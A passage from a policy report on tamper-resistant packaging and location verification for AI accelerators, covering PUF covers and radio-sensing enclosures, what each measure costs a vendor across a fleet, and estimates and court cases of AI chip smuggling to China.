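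A battery also limits how closely the circuit can monitor the mesh. *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures* (Obermaier and Immler, 2018) argues that a sensitive measurement needs more power than a battery can sustain for years. The measuring circuit that Immler's group later built draws about 0.6 watts, so a 7.5 watt-hour lithium cell would run it for about 12.5 hours. Battery-backed modules therefore have to use a much cruder check.

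### Covers that supply their own key

Obermaier and Immler's alternative is an enclosure that acts as a physical unclonable function (PUF). The device derives its key from the physical properties of the cover, so drilling through the cover damages the key. The key doesn't exist while the device is off, so the cover needs no monitoring then. The group's 2018 version used a custom-made envelope. *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* describes a later version that uses an ordinary flexible circuit board, which many factories can produce.

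The cover is about a quarter of a millimetre thick. Inside it, 16 electrodes cross another 16, and each of the 256 crossings acts as a capacitor whose capacitance depends on small variations in manufacturing. When the device starts, a circuit under the cover first checks for cut or touching electrodes. It then compares neighbouring capacitors to produce 128 values, corrects errors in them and derives the key, which unlocks the device's stored secrets. While the device runs, the same circuit keeps checking the cover and raises an alarm if the cover changes.

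Immler and colleagues measured 115 covers and estimated that each held about 665 bits of randomness under ideal conditions. A strong key needs 256 bits, although error correction uses up part of the surplus. The measurements required at start-up take about 0.4 seconds. At room temperature, up to 0.1% of the values differed from those enrolled. At that rate, about 12% of starts would contain at least one error among 128 values, so the design depends on error correction, as an SRAM PUF does.

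The physical attacks covered far fewer samples. Immler and colleagues carried out seven attack tests on a handful of covers, most of them with holes about 0.3 mm wide:

- A hole of that size always cut at least one electrode in each direction, and the first integrity check detected every cut.
- With that check switched off, they expected an unrepaired hole to change at least 23 of the 128 values. The device could then no longer rebuild its key, and an attacker would have to guess about 80 bits.
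- In two tests they repaired the damage, and only 18 and 8 values changed. They concede that someone who obtained all the other values could then feasibly compute the missing ones. A second type of measurement still exposed the attack both times.

These results are encouraging for a cover made with ordinary factory methods, but the designers were testing their own product and aimed for security comparable to level 3, not level 4. They do not claim complete protection. In some ways their tests were harder on the cover than a real attack would be, because they knew the design and could switch off its defences at will.

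Doing without a battery also has a drawback, because an unpowered PUF cover cannot respond to an attack, whereas an IBM card in a warehouse can erase its keys as soon as someone cuts into it. An intruder can work on the PUF cover for as long as he wants, so its security depends on his being unable to avoid damaging it or to undo the damage.

### Radio sensing of a whole case

Wrapping a mesh around a complete server is difficult, and a technician who opens the mesh cannot reseal it. Staat and colleagues avoided the mesh by placing two antennas inside a metal case and measuring how radio waves travelled between them. The waves reflect off everything in the case, so a new object changes the pattern. A monitor compares each reading with a reference taken at the factory and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold.

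They tested it for ten days on a working Dell server while its processor load rose and fell every few hours. A robot repeatedly lowered a needle 1 mm thick through holes in the lid to a depth of 40 mm. Laboratory equipment detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions, and commercial radio chips costing less than $5 each detected it at 90 to 108.

The 117 positions included only places that the antennas covered well. Staat and colleagues left out about 50 other places that the needle could reach, mostly in a region where the signal was weak. An attacker would choose places with a weak signal first, though more antennas might cover that region.

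The absence of false alarms is also weak evidence that they are rare, because Staat and colleagues set the threshold so that no normal reading crossed it. Even with a threshold fixed in advance, ten days without a false alarm on one server would only rule out rates above roughly 0.3 a day, or about 100 a year, by the same rule of thumb as for the GPU fingerprints. The test did not include shipping, changes in humidity or years of ageing.

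A follow-up experiment shows how sensitive the method is to moving parts. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues, 2025) used a desktop computer, a thinner needle and a much narrower radio band, since regulators may not permit the original's 7 GHz. The experiment also added a small panel of 64 reflectors, which software can adjust to change how the waves bounce around the case.

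| Set-up in the narrow band | False alarms | Insertions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Random reflector settings, fan off | None | 24% |
| Random settings, fan on, same threshold | 83% | 7% |
| Random settings, fan on, higher threshold | None | 77% |
| Tuned reflectors, fan on, same threshold | 2.4% | 20% |
| Tuned reflectors, fan on, higher threshold | None | 23% |

Without tuning, one running fan made the system nearly useless at either threshold. Tuning the panel removed most of the fan's effect, but a 2.4% false alarm rate is still far too high for a device that erases keys. At one reading a minute, that rate would cause about 35 false alarms a day. The monitor could wait for several suspicious readings in a row before reacting, but that would give an intruder more time.

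Radio sensing has one clear advantage for data centres, which is that a technician can close the case after a repair and record a new reference. It still needs a battery, because Staat and colleagues require the system to treat any loss of power as a possible break-in.

### Why an AI accelerator is hard to seal

Heat is the first obstacle. Nvidia's H100 draws up to 700 watts, and its Blackwell successors draw 1,000 watts or more, while a payment module probably uses a few tens of watts. The temperature drop across a layer of material is

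Δ*T* = *P* × *d* / (*k* × *A*),

where *P* is the heat flow in watts, *d* the thickness, *k* the material's thermal conductivity and *A* the area. The cover that Immler and colleagues made measures 14 by 14 cm and contains 0.129 mm of plastic, which conducts roughly 0.2 watts per metre per degree. If 30 watts spread evenly over the cover, the drop is about 1 °C. At 1,000 watts it is 33 °C, and that ignores the air and resin underneath. Heat from a GPU is also far more concentrated. Through an area the size of the H100's die, about 8 square centimetres, 1,000 watts would need a drop of nearly 800 °C.

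The heat therefore has to leave through metal, and on the most powerful systems a liquid then carries it away. Removing 1,000 watts with water that warms by 10 °C takes about 1.4 litres a minute, so an enclosure needs an inlet and an outlet for every accelerator or group of accelerators. Each is a gap in the mesh that the designer has to protect in some other way. The metal plate that carries the coolant at least covers the top of the chip, but technicians must be able to remove it, so the enclosure would need a sensor to detect when they do.

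Temperature also affects the sensing. Immler and colleagues tested their cover between −20 and +60 °C, but a busy accelerator can be hotter than 60 °C. A large mesh is harder to make without faults, too. If 2% of covers were manufactured with a broken track, about 18% of covers ten times as large would have one.

High-speed memory also makes an AI accelerator harder to enclose. Stacks of memory sit beside the processor in the same package and share its heat and cooling. An enclosure meant to keep a customer's model secret would have to protect this memory, but one that only secures location checks could leave it out, since the memory need not hold the attestation key.

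The links between chips are another problem. An H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes a second with other GPUs over many fine connections, all of which would have to pass through the enclosure wall without the mesh disturbing their signals. A payment module handles short messages, so it needs much less bandwidth.

Tamper-resistant packaging also complicates repair. Technicians in a large cluster routinely replace cables, cooling parts and faulty boards. If a sealed unit erases its keys whenever they open it, someone other than the owner has to install new ones, because an owner who could do so could open the unit, tamper with the chip and reseal it with new keys. The vendor would have to send its own staff or take the unit back, and the cost would depend heavily on how often machines that nobody has tampered with need repair.

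### Protecting one block or the whole board

Most of these problems disappear if the vendor protects only the part of the chip that signs. A security block inside the die doesn't add a layer that heat must pass through, and it needs no openings for pipes or cables. Technicians can work on the rest of the server without triggering the tamper response. If the chip derives its key from a PUF, the block needs no battery, so the vendor can ship and store the chips normally.

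The block takes up very little space. It probably needs fewer than ten million transistors, which is about 0.01% of the number in an H100. Most of the vendor's cost would be for design and testing.

A hardened block is enough for location verification, which only requires the chip to sign promptly with a key that nobody else has. A regulator that wants the chip to obey other rules, such as a limit on how much computing it may do, would need more protection, because the owner could interfere with the rest of the chip without touching the block.

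Ansari describes a proposal by James Petrie to scatter thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block has fewer than 40,000 transistors, checks a licence and can switch off some of the chip's essential logic. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of the H100's area. An attacker would have to defeat a great many blocks, but no common barrier protects them.

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG) puts the protection in one place. A separate guarantee processor inside a tamper-resistant enclosure monitors all instructions and data passing to and from the AI chip. It can enforce any rules the parties have agreed on, and it might destroy the chip if it detects tampering. Ansari considers this easier to harden than scattered blocks, but it has a single point of failure. Nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down, which matters because the device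 must keep up with hundreds of gigabytes a second.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that designing and testing a version of FlexHEG that can be retrofitted to existing chips could take less than two years. Mass production and installation would take another year, so the first protected clusters would be running about three years after work began. Ansari cites a slower estimate for mechanisms built into new chips, with 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough are in use. Retrofitting explains part of the gap, because a vendor that can upgrade old chips does not have to wait for customers to replace them.

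Two years looks optimistic for the enclosure itself, because Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof server enclosures and on-chip tamper protection among the problems that still need research. They think that some external devices could be retrofitted, but that the strongest versions would need new hardware around the chip. A vendor can fit an enclosure before exporting a chip, but adding one to a chip already abroad would require the owner's cooperation, which a smuggler's customer would be unlikely to give.

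### How far each attacker would get

Tamper-resistant packaging, like a PUF, does little against a gray-market smuggler, who can sell a sealed accelerator as easily as an unsealed one. Good seals would help inspectors notice that someone had opened a server or swapped its parts. A vendor that wants more protection could add a lid switch, as on Amazon's appliance, without buying a mesh.

A hardened block is most valuable against an organised network, which could easily afford the kind of key extraction that researchers demonstrated on server processors in 2025. A well-designed block with its own shield and sensors should push the network towards using a specialist laboratory and force it to repeat the physical work on every chip. Neither the block nor a PUF will help against a firmware flaw that reveals the key.

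A full enclosure would make each attempt riskier, but the risk depends on what the enclosure does when it detects an intruder. If one attempt in five succeeds, the network would set off the protection on an average of four other chips for every key it obtained. If the enclosure only erases keys, those four chips still work and the network can still sell them, though each becomes another missing chip that the regulator may ask about. If the enclosure disables the chip, the network also loses the hardware. A false alarm would also disable an honest customer's chip, so a vendor could accept this response only with a very low false-alarm rate, which no published test has demonstrated.

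Existing evidence doesn't show whether tamper-resistant packaging would stop a state service. Evaluators test a module against a stated amount of effort, and as Immler and colleagues put it, some attack will always be possible and the question is how much work it takes. They also separate the work of developing an attack, which may use up several devices, from the work of carrying it out. A state could buy hundreds of accelerators to practise on and keep a team at it for years, and no certificate covers an attack on that scale.

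Staat and colleagues knew of no public report of a successful attack on a state-of-the-art security module of this kind. That is mildly reassuring, but manufacturers keep their designs secret, few outsiders study them, and an intelligence service that had broken one would not announce it.

Ansari suggests that governments seek tamper-evident assurance rather than expect hardware to be tamper-proof against states. His model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which verifies that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors can visit a site and check whether anyone has disturbed their seals. This could work between states that have signed an agreement and admit each other's inspectors, but a state that smuggled its chips has no reason to let anyone inspect the seals.

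## What hardening costs a vendor across a whole fleet

A vendor pays for hardening in several ways: engineering before the first sale, parts in every chip, servers and staff each year, and honest customers' chips that fail a check or erase a key by mistake. The cost per chip over its working life is

*C* = *E*/*N* + *M* + *T* × (*R*/*N* + *L*)

where *E* is the one-off cost of engineering, *N* the number of chips sold, *M* the added parts and silicon area per chip, *T* the service life in years, *R* the yearly running cost for the whole fleet, and *L* the expected loss per chip per year from false alarms and failures. The formula ignores interest and treats all the chips as sold on the same day. Both simplifications matter less than the uncertainty in the inputs.

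### A budget for one million chips

Hardening costs are easier to judge relative to an accelerator's price. *Valuing AI Servers*, by the valuation consultancy Kroll, puts Nvidia's current systems at up to $3.5 million per rack. With 72 GPUs in a rack, as in Nvidia's NVL72 systems, that comes to about $49,000 per GPU, though the price also covers processors, networking and cooling. The budget below assumes $30,000 per chip, which makes hardening a somewhat larger share of the chip's price.

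The cost of landmarks is the easiest to calculate. The published estimate is $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. For a fleet of one million chips, that is $2.50 to $12.50 per chip per year, or $12.50 to $62.50 per chip over five years. In the table, P marks a published estimate and A marks an assumption.

| Measure | Engineering per chip | Parts and area per chip | Running cost per chip per year | Expected loss per chip per year | Five-year total per chip |
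|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated attestation | $1 (P) | $0 (P) | $1 (A) | Counted under landmarks | $6 |
| Landmarks | Included in running cost (A) | $0 (P) | $2.50 to $12.50 (P) | $3.65 (A) | $31 to $81 |
| SRAM PUF | $10 (A) | $1 (A) | $0 (A) | $3 (A) | $26 |
| Hardened security block | $50 (A) | $4 (A) | $0 (A) | $1 (A) | $59 |
| Sealed enclosure | $100 (A) | $500 (A) | $0 (A) | $39 (A) | $795 |

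The expected losses rest on these assumptions:

- The daily location check wrongly flags one chip in 10,000, and each flag takes $100 of staff time.
- Each year, 0.01% of chips with a PUF permanently lose the ability to recover their key, and the vendor replaces them.
- Tamper sensors trigger falsely on 0.1% of chips a year. A security block then erases its key, and the vendor spends $1,000 on installing a new one. An enclosure disables the chip.
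- The vendor's engineers replace 0.45% of the enclosed chips each year, at an extra $2,000 each because of the seal.

The first four measures together cost $122 to $172 per chip, about 0.5% of its price. Adding the enclosure raises the total to $917 to $967, or about 3%. The enclosure figure is the least reliable because it depends heavily on a guess about the price of parts. If the parts cost $2,000 instead of $500, the enclosure alone would cost $2,295 per chip.

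Silicon area hardly matters unless a design uses a lot of it. The $4 figure for the security block is its share of the chip's transistors multiplied by the chip's full selling price. The scattered security blocks that Ansari describes take up as much as 1% of the chip, which would cost $300 by the same method. On a chip already close to the largest size a factory can print, that 1% has to be taken from the computing circuits.

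Fleet size matters more. A smaller vendor that sells 100,000 chips has almost the same engineering and landmark bills, so the first four measures would cost it roughly $830 to $1,330 per chip. Small vendors would therefore gain a lot from sharing a landmark network with Nvidia or using one that the government pays for.

### False triggers

Suppose a vendor's fleet has one million chips worth $30,000 each, and false tamper triggers disable 0.1% of them a year. The vendor or its customers would lose 1,000 chips a year, worth $30 million. Over five years, that comes to $150 for each chip in the fleet, more than twice the highest estimate of the cost of running the landmarks. If a false trigger only erases the chip's key, and an engineer can install a new one for $1,000, the yearly loss falls to $1 million.

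Proving that sensors are reliable enough to disable chips takes a lot of testing. To keep the loss to $1 per chip per year, no more than one chip in 30,000 could trigger falsely in a year. By the rule of thumb for tests with zero failures, a vendor would have to run 90,000 enclosures for a year with no false triggers to show this. Showing the 0.1% rate would still take 3,000 enclosures. By comparison, the radio-sensing test by Staat and colleagues covered one server for ten days.

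False triggers may also happen together, so the average loss understates the worst case. Enclosures at the highest FIPS level react when the temperature leaves its normal range, and a cooling failure heats a whole hall at once. If it triggered 10,000 enclosures that disable their chips, the loss would be $300 million. The vendor could set a wider temperature range or make the enclosures erase only their keys. If they erased only their keys, the owner would still have 10,000 working GPUs, but none would respond to the location check.

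### One hundred flags a day

A wrong location flag costs much less, but there are many more checks. If each chip is checked once a day and one check in 10,000 raises a false alarm, a fleet of one million chips produces 100 wrong flags a day, or 36,500 a year. At $100 each, they cost $3.65 million a year, which is more than the lower estimate for running the landmark network.

Engineers who run large GPU fleets already deal with rates like this. In their talk *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers*, Nvidia engineers Hoffman and Smith (2026) call a 0.01% failure rate a daily guarantee in a fleet of more than 10,000 GPUs. If the rate is daily, that is an average of about one failure a day, not a guarantee, but their point holds for any large operator.

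Flagging a chip only after it fails twice in a row reduces wrong flags, but works better when the second check comes late enough for network faults to clear. If the two failures were independent, the chance of a wrong flag would be one in 100 million, and the fleet would produce one every 100 days. They are not independent, because the network fault that spoiled the first check is often still there for the second. *MCCL* (2026), which proposes communication software for GPU clusters, cites evidence that faults caused by congestion last 72 minutes on average, and that hardware faults can last much longer. If the congestion durations follow an exponential distribution, a second check would meet the same congestion 93% of the time after five minutes and 43% of the time after an hour. Almost all of it would have cleared by the next day.

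Those faults occur inside clusters, but a slow internet route can last indefinitely. Suppose that 10 of the 100 daily failures come from chips with permanently poor routes. Those 10 chips would fail every day, and repeating the test would not clear them. A site visit would clear them, which is one reason to investigate by building rather than by chip.

A false alarm rate of one in 10,000 may also be too optimistic. In Sheng and colleagues' largest network, 5% of honest machines failed a 1,000 km limit. At that rate, 50,000 chips would fail in an honest fleet of one million. Data centres should do better, but nobody has published a false alarm rate for a large fleet of AI chips.

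Equipment failures inside the data centre cause a different kind of false alarm, in which chips go silent together. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that in Alibaba's network, 0.057% of the links between servers and rack switches fail each month, and 0.051% of the switches crash or have critical errors. With one link per GPU, a million-chip fleet would lose about 570 links a month. If each switch served 64 GPUs, about eight switches would fail a month, and each failure could silence 64 chips at once. From outside, this looks rather like someone unplugging a row of servers to sell them. Alibaba avoids most such outages by connecting each server to two switches. Elsewhere, a grace period of several days gives technicians time to replace the switch before anyone raises an alarm.

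### How often GPUs need replacing

The cost of repairing a sealed unit depends on how often someone has to open it. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) provides the best direct evidence on GPU replacement, from a study of 1,056 GPUs at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications.

| GPU | Number | Days observed | Replaced | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 448 | 895 | 4 | 0.36% |
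| H100 | 608 | 146 | 2 | 0.82% |
| Both | 1,056 | | 6 | 0.45% |

At 0.45% a year, a fleet of one million chips would need 4,500 replacements annually. Six events are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the 95% confidence interval is about 0.16% to 0.97%. The rate for AI companies could also be higher, because these GPUs were busy only about half the time and the count excludes the initial testing period, when errors were about ten times as frequent.

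The four failed A100s would not start up, while the two failed H100s had memory errors that their built-in repair could not fix. A GPU that won't start cannot attest, so an honest owner cannot prove remotely that it is dead. The regulator would have to accept the owner's word or ask for the GPU itself. Avellar and Grunewald, who quote the 0.45% rate, suggest random requests to return a chip within 24 to 48 hours, and argue that data centres already swap enough GPUs for this to add little work. It would be sensible to start these requests with dead GPUs. The 0.45% rate also limits how many chips an owner can plausibly write off. Someone with 1,000 GPUs would expect to lose four or five a year, so a claim of 50 would need explaining.

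Newer studies of larger fleets mostly count interruptions to training:

- *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites Meta's 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 H100s. In its own data, from 504 of the newer B200 GPUs over 55 days, a GPU dropped out of its server twice.
- *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a job on about 32,000 GPUs in which hardware caused 78% of the interruptions. GPU memory accounted for 155 of them and faulty GPU computation for 50.
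- *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM saw hardware failure rates of 2 to 5% a month in its AI clusters, with many failures needing repair by the vendor.

Most errors end with a restart or a reset, so interruption counts are a poor estimate of replacements. Cui and colleagues logged 16,642 critical errors but only six replacements. In two studies cited by *Leto* (2026), a simple restart on the same hardware was enough to resume training after 22.7% of failures in 19 large jobs at ByteDance and 73% of failures on a 256-GPU system. Many of the remaining failures may have needed only a reset, which a technician can do without opening anything.

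### Repairing and reselling a sealed unit

The IBM figure matters most if the vendor seals whole servers. It probably counts failures of all kinds of parts, including fans, cables and power supplies, and in a sealed server all of these sit behind the tamper sensors. Suppose the million chips sit in 125,000 servers of eight GPUs each, 2 to 5% of the servers fail each month, and half of the failures require someone to open the case. The vendor's engineers would make 15,000 to 37,500 visits a year. At $2,000 a visit, that adds $150 to $375 per chip over five years. Sealing each accelerator separately leaves the fans and cables outside, and 4,500 replacements a year at the same price would add $45 per chip.

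Waiting for repairs also costs money. At Cui and colleagues' site, returning a failed server to service took an average of 0.88 hours for A100s and 2.2 hours for H100s, mostly because a reboot was enough. If a sealed server with eight GPUs waits three days for the vendor's engineer, it loses about $1,150 of work at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour. Large training jobs also need spare GPUs to cover this downtime. Cui and colleagues simulated a month-long job on 608 H100s and found that it needed 5% more GPUs to stay available 99.9% of the time. Cutting the repair time from 2.2 hours to five minutes reduced this to 2%. Repairs that took longer than 2.2 hours would raise it above 5%.

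Sealed units are also harder to resell. A second owner would need the vendor to confirm the seal was intact, update the registry and perhaps replace a battery. The vendor would have to keep offering these services for products it no longer sells. If a five-year-old accelerator would otherwise sell for $3,000 and buyers pay 10% less because it is sealed, the first owner loses $300, more than the first four measures cost together. The resale price and the discount are both assumptions, but large customers plan for resale value and would probably ask for a lower price up front.

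Without an enclosure, reselling a chip requires only paperwork. Under the implementation plan that builds on IAPS's paper, owners would report when they sell or retire a chip. Maarten Bron of the test-equipment company Keysight told Semiconductor Engineering that someone who extracted a discarded chip's identifiers could in theory give another processor a false identity. The vendor can prevent this at little cost by revoking the certificate of every chip that owners report as scrapped.

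### Design time and certification

Software measures can reach customers within about a year and can be added to chips that have already left the factory. A PUF or a hardened block has to go into the design before production, and if adding it delays the product, the delay can cost more than the engineering. For a product that sells one million units a year at $30,000 each, every month of delay holds back $2.5 billion of sales. Most of those customers would wait, but if 2% bought from a competitor, the vendor would lose $50 million in revenue, as much as the assumed engineering budget for the block. A vendor can avoid most of the delay cost by designing the block into the next generation from the start. A law that required it in a chip already close to production would be much more expensive.

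Certification adds a fee and a delay. The budget counts the fee under engineering, and even a $5 million fee would add only $5 per chip. The delay is harder to manage because an evaluation normally applies to a particular version of the hardware and firmware. If the vendor finds a flaw that leaks keys, it must either release a fix immediately, which may leave chips running uncertified firmware, or leave the flaw open while evaluators review the fix. Confining certification to a small part of the chip, such as a security block, reduces the number of updates that affect the certified part.

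### Backdoors and buyers' trust

The largest cost might be lost customers. If 1% of the million sales went to competitors because buyers distrusted the chips, the vendor would lose $300 million in revenue. At an assumed profit margin of 50%, that is $150 in lost profit per chip in the fleet, about as much as the first four measures combined.

A foreign government that buys AI chips for its own agencies could reasonably ask what else a chip might do if it reports its location to an American company. Nvidia has reason to worry about this after the Chinese regulator's questions, and has said publicly that it wants “No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware.” in its chips.

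The usual reply is that reporting a location and shutting down a chip are separate functions. *The Chip Security Act*, by CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says that the software would run separately from the customer's work, could not see models or data, and would leave a chip working even if someone moved it. The vendor would hold the location data and tell the authorities only if it had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The group also cites Nvidia's own statements that software-based location verification is “technically feasible to develop” and that software features under the user's control are not hardware backdoors. Tao Burga makes a similar distinction in Semiconductor Engineering. He thinks verification adds no real attack surface, while geofencing, which disables a chip outside an approved area, gives an attacker a new function to take over.

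This reply works for the narrow check, but it has gaps. Under the wording CAIS Action Fund quotes, nobody may read the bill as requiring a “kill switch or geofencing mechanism”. That leaves a vendor free to add one, though CAIS Action Fund claims the bill forbids kill switches. Some supporters of location verification want more than reporting. IAPS lists region locking, which disables a chip or limits its abilities when nobody can verify its location, among the possible next steps. The implementation plan suggests slowing or deactivating chips that fail the check, after thorough testing. A suspicious buyer may therefore accept today's software and still worry about the next firmware update.

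The promise that the owner controls the software also conflicts with the software's purpose, because the owner could switch off the location check before selling the chips. A vendor could resolve much of this by publishing the source code, as Nvidia has done for its monitoring agent, and by letting the regulator see when chips stop reporting instead of making the software impossible to remove. Buyers who refuse to run the software could accept on-site audits, which CAIS Action Fund says the bill also allows.

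There is also a practical case for leaving out remote shut-off, since one stopped GPU can interrupt a whole training job. If a failed location check disabled the chip, a job on 16,384 GPUs would have about 1.6 extra interruptions a day at the one-in-10,000 rate. Meta's job of that size already had nearly eight a day, so the check would add about a fifth. A tamper response that disables the chip has the same drawback, even though its trigger is local, and customers would probably want the contract to cover it. A tamper response that erases only the attestation key avoids the problem.

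### The measures side by side

Prices in the table below are five-year totals from the budget, and "estimated" covers both published estimates and assumptions. The table also includes GPU fingerprinting, which the budget leaves out because nobody has built a version ready for use. A daily run of 2.9 seconds, the length in Tee and Happel's test, would take about 0.003% of a GPU's time. Recording five years of fingerprints before sale would take 12 hours and cost about $24 at $2 per GPU-hour.

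| Measure | Area | Price per chip | Performance | Reliability | Time to deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated attestation | None on recent chips (estimated) | $6 (estimated) | Under 1% of the server's processor (estimated by Nvidia) | Rate of missed checks across a fleet unknown | 6 to 12 months (estimated) |
| Landmarks | None (estimated) | $31 to $81 (estimated) | One short signed reply per measurement (estimated) | 5% of honest machines failed a 1,000 km limit (measured, but not on AI chips) | About a year (estimated) |
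| SRAM PUF | About 0.001% of transistors (estimated) | $26 (estimated) | No delay to replies if the chip derives its key at start-up (estimated) | Under one failure in 10¹² readings (vendor's figure); ageing in AI chips unknown | 2 to 3 years, with a new chip (estimated) |
| GPU fingerprint | None (estimated) | $24 for recording; the rest unknown | 2.9 seconds per run (measured) | 98.8% correct matches among 24 GPUs (measured); drift over years unknown | Unknown |
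| Hardened security block | About 0.01% of transistors (estimated) | $59 (estimated) | Little or no effect (estimated) | False trigger rate unknown | 2 to 3 years, with a new chip (estimated) |
| Sealed enclosure | None on the chip; extra space in the rack unknown | $795, mostly assumed (estimated) | Unknown if it relays the chip's data | False trigger rate in data centres unknown | About 3 years as a retrofit (estimated) |

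## What smugglers earn and what each defence would cost them

A vendor could add all of these measures except the sealed enclosure for under $200 a chip. How much smuggling the measures would prevent depends on what smugglers earn and what they would have to spend to get around them.

### How many chips reach China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of controlled chips to China through the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, so a newer chip counts as more than one. The median would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

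Epoch AI ran simulations on two separate bodies of evidence and blended the results:

- **Diversion.** Indictments and press investigations allege that about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, were diverted or are missing. Epoch AI discounts this for false allegations and for chips that may never have arrived, then scales it up on the assumption that only about a quarter of diversion comes to light. The median is 530,000.
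- **Resale.** Journalists have counted sellers inside China and asked how much they sell. Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers by the chips each one moves in a year, and adds an allowance for buyers who import without a broker. The median is 700,000.

The two results overlap, which is somewhat reassuring, but the evidence for both is weak. Two cases, Super Micro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for almost 90% of the alleged diversion. The assumption that a quarter of diversion is detected is based on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and Epoch AI concedes that it cannot confidently choose between 10% and 80%. Most of the resale figures come from people with something to sell.

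CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gave an earlier median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024. Epoch AI's median for the same year is 169,000. Epoch AI took much of its resale model from CNAS, so their agreement is weaker support for either estimate than it seems.

Nvidia describes chip smuggling as a tiny problem. After a security firm found B300s, among Nvidia's most powerful chips, in the network of the state-owned China Telecom, a spokesperson replied that recent court cases had found diversion of "less than one half of one percent" of controlled products. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reports the reply, which also mentions tens of millions of GPUs in approved countries.

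The two claims are compatible. Half a percent of 20 million GPUs is 100,000, more than the roughly 80,000 chips that Epoch AI attributes to the Super Micro case. Nvidia compares the chips in court cases with worldwide sales, while Epoch AI tries to include undetected smuggling and compares its estimate with the chips China has. The comparison with China's chips is more relevant to export controls.

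### What the known cases required

The cases that have become public involved a lot of lying and almost no engineering.

The Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* reports that a Texas businessman and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty over a scheme that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. They falsified shipping papers and received more than $50 million from China. Prosecutors separately charged two other men, and allege that one had workers replace Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company, "SANDKYAN", and that the paperwork described the GPUs as generic computer parts.

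This is well-funded gray-market smuggling. Some of the buyers allegedly said that the GPUs were for customers in the United States, so a location check that applied only to exported chips would have missed those GPUs. A registry that included domestic sales would at least have listed them as chips that never reported their location.

The Super Micro case belongs in the organised tier. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that the defendants directed a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. To satisfy auditors, the defendants allegedly staged thousands of dummy servers in a warehouse, and cameras recorded two men using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers. According to Avellar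 and Grunewald's summary of the indictment, one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. The charges are unproven.

A dummy server cannot sign a challenge, but the company could have avoided this test by saying the servers were still in their boxes. Regulators would therefore need a deadline by which every chip must be installed and reporting. If the deadline had been 60 days and the company had bought servers at a steady rate over two years, it would have missed the deadline after buying about $200 million worth, 8% of the alleged total. The scheme reportedly grew over time, so the company would probably have bought even less before first missing the deadline.

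Taiwanese prosecutors have charged nine people, including Super Micro employees and an Nvidia manager, in connection with 130 B300 servers, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). The group allegedly got 74 servers to China before Taiwan's Coast Guard seized the other 56, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Sought Taipei's Help Over Employee's Chip Smuggling Case*. Nvidia disputes the charges against its manager and says it found no sign that he knew of the diversion. The scheme allegedly relied on a trading firm already approved to buy GPUs, so it needed trust and contacts. B300s support attestation, so location checks would have flagged the 74 missing servers once their responses were overdue. No check on running chips could have intercepted the other 56 as the Coast Guard did.

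The small traders that C4ADS (2026) traced through customs and procurement records are at the bottom of the scale. The 50 shipments it found through Vietnam, India and Malaysia were worth $13.4 million in total, an average of about $268,000 each. Chinese universities and research institutes also bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million, mostly by including them in larger contracts with little-known suppliers. None of this takes technical skill. Many of the shipped chips were older models that Nvidia's service does not attest.

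C4ADS also examined who owns Megaspeed, which imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that Commerce began looking into the company in 2024, and that the joint statement on the criminal investigation announced no charges. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 GPUs at the company's sites, while reported imports were at least 136,000. The missing chips might be in storage or somewhere Nvidia did not look. Daily attestation would have narrowed down where they were much faster than a site count, because each running chip would have identified itself.

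The published accounts of these cases don't mention anyone attacking a chip. Smugglers had no reason to, since no location check was in force. Although the cases are good evidence of what smugglers can do with paperwork, we can infer little from them about what smugglers would do if paperwork were no longer enough.

### The premium for a smuggled chip

The prices below are for servers with eight GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips* gives the 2025 price for the B200, the B300's predecessor, from a Financial Times investigation. The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, a Reuters story, covers late 2025 and April 2026. The later figures come from Thubron's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*, *倒卖B300* (2026) by the Chinese magazine Caijing (财经杂志), and Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned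 Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*. The last column is the price difference per GPU, converted at about seven yuan to the dollar where the source gives only yuan.

| Date | Server | Price in China | Price in the US | Premium per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | B200 | $420,000 to $490,000 | About a third less | Over $12,500 |
| Late 2025 | B300 | About $570,000 | $500,000 | $9,000 |
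| April 2026 | B300 | $1 million | $550,000 | $56,000 |
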